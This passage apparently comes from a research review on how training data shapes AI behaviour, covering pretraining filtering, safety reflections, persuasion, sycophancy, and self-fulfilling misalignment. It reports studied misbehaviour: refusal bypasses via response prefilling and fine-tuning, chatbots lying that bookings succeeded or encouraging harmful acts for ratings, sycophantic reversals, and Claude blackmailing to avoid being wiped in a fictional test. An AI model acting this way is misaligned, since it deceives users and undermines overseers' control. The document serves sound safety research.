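Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even perfectly safe pretraining data would not be enough to prevent harmful answers, because a model can work them out from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A sentence saying that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but one saying that heart failure can be caused by drug B counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause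 heart failure.

The researchers trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of this data, then taught them all to refuse harmful requests. All of the models refused harmful requests made directly. The table shows how often two attacks got around the refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attacker writes the start of the response | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
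| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered models had learned the facts in one direction and could reverse them. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46 to 53.89 per cent. Because this world was built to give harmful facts harmless counterparts, the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is in real text.

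The reflections in the last row come from Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method that Li and colleagues propose. Software splits each pretraining document into passages of about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and the software inserts the label directly after the passage. After an "Unsafe" label, it also inserts the token that ends a text. The model learns to predict the labels as well as the text, so when it writes a response, it periodically labels what it has written and stops if the label is "Unsafe". Post-training uses the same format. Unlike the tags in *Safety Pretraining*, these labels work with ordinary text generation.

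For a more realistic test, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave one model reflections throughout training and another only in post-training. The first recognised 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses and the second 80.4 per cent, though slightly more of the first model's alarms were false. The first model also kept checking itself for longer when fine-tuned on harmful examples.

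After such fine-tuning, it complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests, while a conventionally trained model and the published *Safety Pretraining* model each complied with more than 75 per cent. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it complied with none. These results depend on two precautions. The company that runs the model mixes about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data, and it starts every response with the token that opens a reflection. Without these precautions, compliance rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent in the first test and from 0 to 20.75 per cent after the mathematics fine-tuning. The method could therefore protect a fine-tuning service, but not an open-weight model, because the person fine-tuning it can leave out both precautions.

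*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a related method. Late in training, it adds back the harmful documents that earlier stages left out, each paired with a written reflection. The loss covers only the reflection, so the model learns to comment on the document without learning to reproduce it.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous biology should still decline questions about it instead of making up answers. The toxicity experiments suggested that this might be hard to teach, because models that had seen little toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested whether it could be taught using their 1.8-billion-parameter models, some of which had learned almost no medicine. They trained the models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, then tried new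 questions of both kinds.

The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model that was given the medical words as input but not trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as it refused health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

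Rathi and Radford think that refusal training only requires these models to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medical words stand out to a model that has never seen them. Toxicity is harder to recognise because most of the words in a toxic passage also appear in harmless text. This may also explain why document filtering failed, since the documents it keeps contain stray medical words that would make medical text more familiar to the model. The experiment did not test this explanation.

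A further test supports the account and shows its main limitation. Probes could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, presumably because the two subjects were equally unfamiliar. A developer could teach such a model to decline medical questions in general, but probably not to answer questions about neurology while declining those about infectious disease.

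## How does training data affect persuasion, flattery and manipulation?

Persuasive writing is harder to filter than medical text because it has no distinctive vocabulary. Adverts, sermons, court judgments, restaurant reviews and letters asking for a refund can all be attempts to change what someone believes or does. A teacher explaining why the Earth isn't flat uses many of the same skills as a fraudster, such as working out what the listener already thinks and answering objections. A filter for persuasive writing would have to remove a great deal of ordinary text, and would probably make the model worse at explaining things.

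Sycophancy and manipulation are narrower than persuasion and more clearly unwanted. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, such as by praising a bad poem or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Both are hard to recognise from the text alone. For example, "You're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, and an argument that leaves something out may be manipulative or just brief.

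Persuasion also involves both ability and propensity. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how often a model tries to persuade people from how often it succeeds. Filtering training data might change one without changing the other.

No published study appears to have removed persuasive writing from pretraining data and measured how persuasive the resulting model was. The evidence comes from post-training, where researchers have added persuasive text, rewarded it or tried to screen it out.

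### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the subject is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which were told to argue for a particular side. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. With a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

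Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other method, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and software sent the one with the highest prediction. The table compares the effects of these methods with those of other changes, in percentage points.

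| Change | Effect on opinion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | +1.59 | Rose among models with the same post-training |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Sending the reply with the highest prediction | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
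| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | About −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

Choosing among drafts raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o. The same method added an average of only 0.63 points to closed models that companies had already heavily post-trained. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasive effects probably comes from post-training, but OpenAI has not published the data that would explain it.

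These results suggest that persuasion would be hard to filter out of a model. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, while instructions based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing did worse than the basic one. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across the experiments, and a model draws those claims from the same factual text that makes it useful. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods are mostly a by-product of making more claims. Removing false statements from the training data might therefore make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

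The weak result for fine-tuning may not hold for other data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of claims and arguments, for about ten passes, made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Models have also improved since 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human competitors included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

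Even honest persuasion data can have side effects. Chang and colleagues took 1,294 arguments about uncontroversial topics, removed the 280 that used deception, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the rest. They then had it talk to simulated users who doubted various claims, without telling it to persuade anyone. It argued for conspiracy theories in 59 per cent of cases, up from 23 per cent before the training. For claims in favour of weakening human control, such as freeing AI from legal constraints, the rate rose from 25 to 33 per cent. It also argued for 4 per cent of plainly harmful claims, which the original model never did. Removing the deceptive arguments was therefore not enough to stop the training from making the model argue for harmful claims. The experiment doesn't show whether removing them helped, because Chang and colleagues compared the trained model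 with the original, not with one trained on all 1,294 arguments.

### How preference data rewards flattery

If people choose flattering answers, preference training can teach a model to flatter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five commercial and open assistants they tested. When a user doubted its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

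"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human choices were responsible for models' flattery. It analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

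Sharma and colleagues examined the preference model that scored responses during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which was trained partly on people's choices between responses. When a user held a mistaken belief, the model scored a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings from non-experts might not solve the problem.

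A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its launch checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but trial users liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

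Users are often right, so counting all agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses from three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The preferred response was the more agreeable one in a larger share of pairs than it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

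On average, the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, but the largest difference in their main breakdown is in a harmful category. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. A developer can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by choosing different raters and instructions, or by giving less weight to the kinds of example where raters reward it. But better preference data would not remove every cause of flattery. In the same study, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

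### Which stage makes a model sycophantic?

Two studies disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training more than doubled sycophancy in Olmo 3. Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and the table shows its sycophancy scores in per cent.

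| Test | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct maths and medical answers (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or reassures when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Gives up correct exam answers (Blank and colleagues) | Not reported | 12 | 32 | About the same |

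The first and last rows report similar tests that differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful objections, some with made-up justifications and citations, and their model already gave way most of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues used short objections such as "Are you sure?" and only questions that all their models had first answered correctly. A milder test leaves more room for the rate of giving way to increase.

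The effect of preference training also depends on how the developer builds the pairs of responses. In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3, another open model, slightly less likely to give up correct answers. Its developers had drawn responses from many models and had one of OpenAI's GPT models choose between them. Nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs simply treat a response from a large model as better than one from a much smaller model. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs made that way, its sycophancy more than doubled.

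Yang and colleagues point out that even if supervised fine-tuning is to blame, human preferences could still be the original source, because much of the data for that stage comes from commercial models that have been through preference training themselves.

### Manipulation learned from user ratings

Training on user ratings can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models played the users of a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rated its replies. In each round, the chatbot wrote new replies and was trained on the well-rated and badly rated ones.

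In one setting, a chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to do so. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and kept giving the others sensible advice. Such behaviour would barely change an average score over all users.

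Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in examples from two existing safety datasets. The behaviour fell very little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. However, the model scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in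 such weather. This kept the ratings up and was harder for the filter to catch.

When users wanted encouragement, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. A pretraining filter works on text that already exists, but here the chatbot kept writing new text, and the ratings rewarded whatever got past the filter. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiment shows how filtering can fail but doesn't measure how often it would fail with real users.

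### Screening examples with persona vectors

Researchers also use a model's activations to screen data for sycophancy, much as they do to find examples that weaken refusals. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Given a description of a trait, software prompts the model to write responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the average of the activations for the first group minus the average for the second.

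The vector can then be used to score training data before any fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the training response, y′ is the response the model would write itself, and a is the model's activations on a response. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which measures how far the difference in activations points along v. A high score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response.

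Suppose activations had only three entries and the sycophancy vector were (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two training responses both have activations of (2, 3, 1), so each lies 3.6 units along the vector:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.6

For the first prompt, the model's own response has activations of (1, 1, 4), or 1.4 units along the vector, so the score is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2. For the second prompt, the model's own response has activations of (2, 2.5, 0), or 3.2 units, so the score is 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4. The two training responses are equally sycophantic, but a developer would remove the first, because training on the second would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

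Kowal and colleagues show that this score roughly approximates an influence function aimed at a whole trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. Leaving out the model's own response cuts the time to 57 seconds, but the two examples above would then get the same score.

To test the method, the researchers built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. They fine-tuned models on each dataset, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the persona-vector score was better than influence functions at choosing which examples to remove from all four datasets, and it was the best of the four methods tested on the opinion and medical datasets. It was less reliable at screening the arithmetic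 dataset for an "evil" trait, where the text looks nothing like that trait.

Finding bad examples is harder in real training data, where nobody has deliberately made half the examples bad. Yang and colleagues used a similar score to look for sycophancy in the data behind their three model families, but compared each example with the average of the training data instead of the model's own response. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from supervised fine-tuning, and many involved invented characters. High-scoring examples also tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly measure tone. To check their directions, Yang and colleagues pushed the models' activations along them, which raised sycophancy by 26.5 points out of 100 in one model and 20.2 in another, but by only 0.8 in Olmo 3. The scores suggest where sycophancy might come from,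 but Yang and colleagues did not remove the suspect datasets and retrain to test whether filtering would reduce it.

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3. They identified the direction in which preference training had shifted the model's activations, then removed the pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed most in that direction. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs made little difference to sycophancy, although an earlier study had used the same method to reduce another unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent after removing 30,000 pairs.

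No pairs in the dataset were obviously responsible for the sycophancy. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving up a correct answer. The sycophancy seems to come from small differences, spread across the dataset, between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on the pairs from one large and one small model, it gave in to the user 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate was 0.6 per cent. Swapping the labels would also teach the model to prefer worse answers, so they recommend pairing models that are about equally sycophantic, or drawing the responses from a large pool of models.

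## Does text about AI systems change how an AI behaves?

Training data contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew and research papers on how a future system might deceive its developers. Developers then tell the finished model that it is an AI. If the model works out how an AI acts from what it has read about AIs, stories of misbehaving machines could make it more likely to misbehave. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people an AI is supposed to serve. Turner has described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical", in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

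The idea that text about AI systems changes how an AI behaves depends on the model applying general statements from its training data to situations the data never described. For example, a model that has read many articles about AIs resisting shutdown might resist when told in a prompt that it is about to be shut down.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training affects an AI's behaviour far more than text about AI systems does. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about misaligned AI, and some readers had told the group that publishing such stories was dangerous. It replies that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more after training on invented documents saying that it constantly cheats on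 its tasks, but even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect.

### Four models with different reading about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, reports the first controlled test of the hypothesis. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents that used AI terms such as "large language models", named a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and other web text replaced it.

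The other two models learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. These were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, and both sets included its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions, and none for the other 1,503, which come from a textbook. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It also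 includes two models that got the synthetic documents only in midtraining, the last 9 per cent of training before post-training.

| Training data | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
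| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |

Before post-training, the aligned examples had by far the largest effect of any data used throughout training, and that effect carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned examples made the model slightly worse on the matched questions and no worse on the others.

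All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The model with aligned examples throughout kept most of its advantage, although its score rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety data in post-training covered users' harmful requests, while their test measures deception and power-seeking by the AI.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one. Post-training may correct bad examples more easily when they appear early, as in the experiments with toxic text. But similar documents made the final model worse when they were added only in midtraining, so this result doesn't justify adding them. The model trained on them throughout also improved sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same, and nobody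 has explained why. Each mixture had only one training run, so some of these results could be due to chance.

Adding aligned examples somewhat reduced general ability. The average score over seven tests was 49 per cent for the unfiltered model, 45 for the model with aligned examples throughout training, and 47 for the one that received them late. Scores fell by 11 points on both a school science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues call the overall reduction minimal, which seems generous for the model with aligned examples throughout, though again they could not measure how much such scores vary between runs.

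Further experiments tested whether more training could undo the effect. Training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the models' scores. But fine-tuning on dangerous medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

### What a two-choice test measures

A model that guesses on this test scores 50 per cent. The unfiltered model's 45 per cent could therefore reflect hardly any preference, rather than a tendency to misbehave nearly half the time. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour whichever option came first, which pushes its score towards 50 because Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders. The 51 per cent after training on misaligned examples is no better evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The 67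 per cent after late exposure is harder to explain by guessing, and so is the filtered model's 22 per cent on the held-out questions, because guessing would have raised that score.

The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. For a small model, the test probably measures what it expects an AI to do. The hypothesis is about those expectations, but they are not the same as what the model would do with real tools and a long task. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which never saw these documents, chose the misaligned action 15 per cent of the time after its normal post-training, compared with 13 per cent for the model with aligned examples throughout. Better ordinary training may therefore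 produce much of the same improvement.

It is also uncertain how far the lesson generalises. The held-out questions cover new scenarios, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar subjects. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction about good AIs, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, the results were much worse than with the targeted documents. Personality tests showed little change in traits such as agreeableness. The targeted documents seem to have taught the models how an AI behaves in the kinds of dilemma that safety researchers write about, but little about its general character.

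### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of aligned examples, another on the same number of tokens of misaligned examples, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not obscure the documents' effect.

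On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but their results were closer together than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. On seven conversation tests, covering topics such as deception and blackmail, both kinds of document mostly helped. The two copies trained on them did at least as well as the third, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did best on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as writing code when the checks can't be passed honestly, the three copies did not differ on average.

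OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which made good behaviour easier to learn in later training. If so, the topic of the stories matters more than their moral. This would also fit the odd result in the smaller study, where including misaligned examples throughout pretraining improved the final model. Alternatively, models trained on a lot of text about AI safety may be better at detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI did not check for this, and if it is the explanation, the improvement on the conversation tests is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

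Anthropic's results are more favourable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. The model, working as an email agent, learns that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore had no training to draw on, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way for such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on the name.

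To change how the model predicted AIs would behave, researchers trained it on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, and that training improved the models further.

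This is the best evidence that text about AIs can change behaviour in situations unlike those in the text. It also supports part of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, though less directly, because Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the bad stories from pretraining to see whether the blackmail stopped. The AI Futures Project could accept most of this evidence. Post-training may well decide how a model behaves in the situations it covers, and text from earlier training may matter mainly in the situations that post-training misses.

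Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations instead of documents. They measured how often the model then blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only lowered the average rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which users faced a dilemma and Claude gave them careful advice, lowered it to about 1 per cent. The model seems to have learned more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it.

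Anthropic has also tested training on documents about a model's specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It trained models on 41 million tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behaviour. These models misbehaved less in agentic tests than models that were only fine-tuned, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

### When later training points the other way

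In these experiments, later training either supported the documents or barely covered their subject. A developer can't count on that, because post-training data contains mistakes and may reward behaviour that the documents warn against. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents, using models with up to 110 billion parameters.

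One experiment used a fictional world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives work to the qualified crews that have had the least. Midtraining used documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter for some models and unrelated text for others. After some general instruction training, all the models learned the task from 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, the Charter's choice was always also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either following the Charter or minimising cost. In the other version, 164 of the examples (2 per cent) showed the dispatcher violating the Charter by picking a cheaper crew.

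The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives led to different crews. The table shows how often the largest model followed the Charter.

| Midtraining | Examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens about the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens about the Charter | 89% | 17% |

Midtraining settled the matter when the examples left it open, but 164 contrary examples almost cancelled it, and five times as much midtraining hardly helped. This isn't just because the scores in the last column are all low. With ambiguous examples, the 190 million tokens multiplied the odds of choosing the Charter's crew over the cheapest by about 19, from 37:55 to 90:7. With the contrary examples they multiplied the odds by about 3, from 5:92 to 13:82. (The remaining choices were other crews or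 unreadable answers.)

Still, the contrary data was stronger than "2 per cent" suggests. The other 98 per cent of the examples did not indicate which motive was right, so the 164 contrary examples were the only evidence on that question in fine-tuning, and all favoured the same motive. The models also learned when 2 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter instead, and the model that had read unrelated text then followed the Charter 77 per cent of the time. A real post-training dataset would probably contain many examples that support the intended values and some that conflict with them. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture in which a tenth of the examples favoured each motive and the rest fitted both, and most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared with that mixture too.

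A developer who only interviewed the models would have missed the change and thought them equally trustworthy. The models with and without the contrary examples knew the Charter equally well and were about as likely to say they would put rules before profit.

Another hope is that midtraining can teach rules that later training examples don't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that followed the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. Every model learned those five almost perfectly, with or without midtraining on the documents about the Charter. On the other two clauses, midtraining on the documents raised the largest model's score from 19 to 53 per cent, but a 27-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 26 to 37 per cent.

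Even this modest transfer relied partly on worked examples in the documents. A separate test used a 12-billion-parameter model and fine-tuning examples that fitted both motives. Midtraining raised Charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent when the documents included worked examples, but only to 37 per cent when they described the Charter in general terms. Developers can't write worked examples for situations they can't foresee, which is a problem if they want a model to behave well in them.

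The method of later training also mattered. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning on assignments that fitted both motives, a model that had been trained on text about the Charter followed it only slightly more often than one that hadn't. When a model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

These experiments mostly used one invented setting and a single training run per condition. A second setting, a fictional version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons, gave similar results. In that setting, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on. Baines and colleagues also cite *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026), which found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when models had to resist pressure or conflict after supervised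 fine-tuning.

### Do the studies disagree?

The studies mostly tested different conditions. Documents about good conduct have a large effect on a model's answers to questions that resemble them, and they can affect which of two interpretations a model learns from ambiguous training data. They have much less effect when later examples clearly contradict them. If this is right, Anthropic's gains lasted because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded the same kind of conduct.

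OpenAI's results fit less well. On agentic tests, stories about good AIs made no difference on average, though training on mathematics and coding problems wouldn't obviously teach a model to ignore them. This may be because OpenAI's documents were about many invented AIs, while Anthropic wrote about Claude by name and explained its values at length. The companies also used different models and tests, and no published experiment has varied these factors one at a time. For now, developers have good reason to try such documents, but not to rely on them in place of good post-training data.

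### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding 1 per cent of aligned text had a far larger effect than removing 9 per cent of the corpus. But the comparison favours adding text, because they wrote the added documents with the test's scenarios in mind. Their filter was also much broader than it needed to be to test the hypothesis. Along with frightening stories about AI, it removed neutral and favourable writing, and even a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. It therefore tested the effect of training on almost no text about AI.

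Combining filtering with aligned examples gave little extra benefit in the finished model. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9 to 4 per cent in models trained on aligned examples throughout. After post-training, the rate was 16 per cent with filtering and 13 per cent without, and the order reversed when a standing instruction told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In models trained without aligned examples, filtering still lowered the rate after post-training, by 4 to 10 percentage points depending on the instruction.

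These results show that filtering can change propensities as well as knowledge, but this filter had a much smaller effect than the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* had on knowledge. Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices by about a third before post-training, and by between an eighth and a quarter after it. The models were the same size as the biology-filtered ones and had nearly the same training, so this comparison is fairer than the one with toxic text.

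Text about bad AIs may even be useful if it ties their bad behaviour to a specific context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when a special marker is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker. It gave misaligned responses on 17 per cent of unrelated tests on average, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Overall, it was also no better than simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice.

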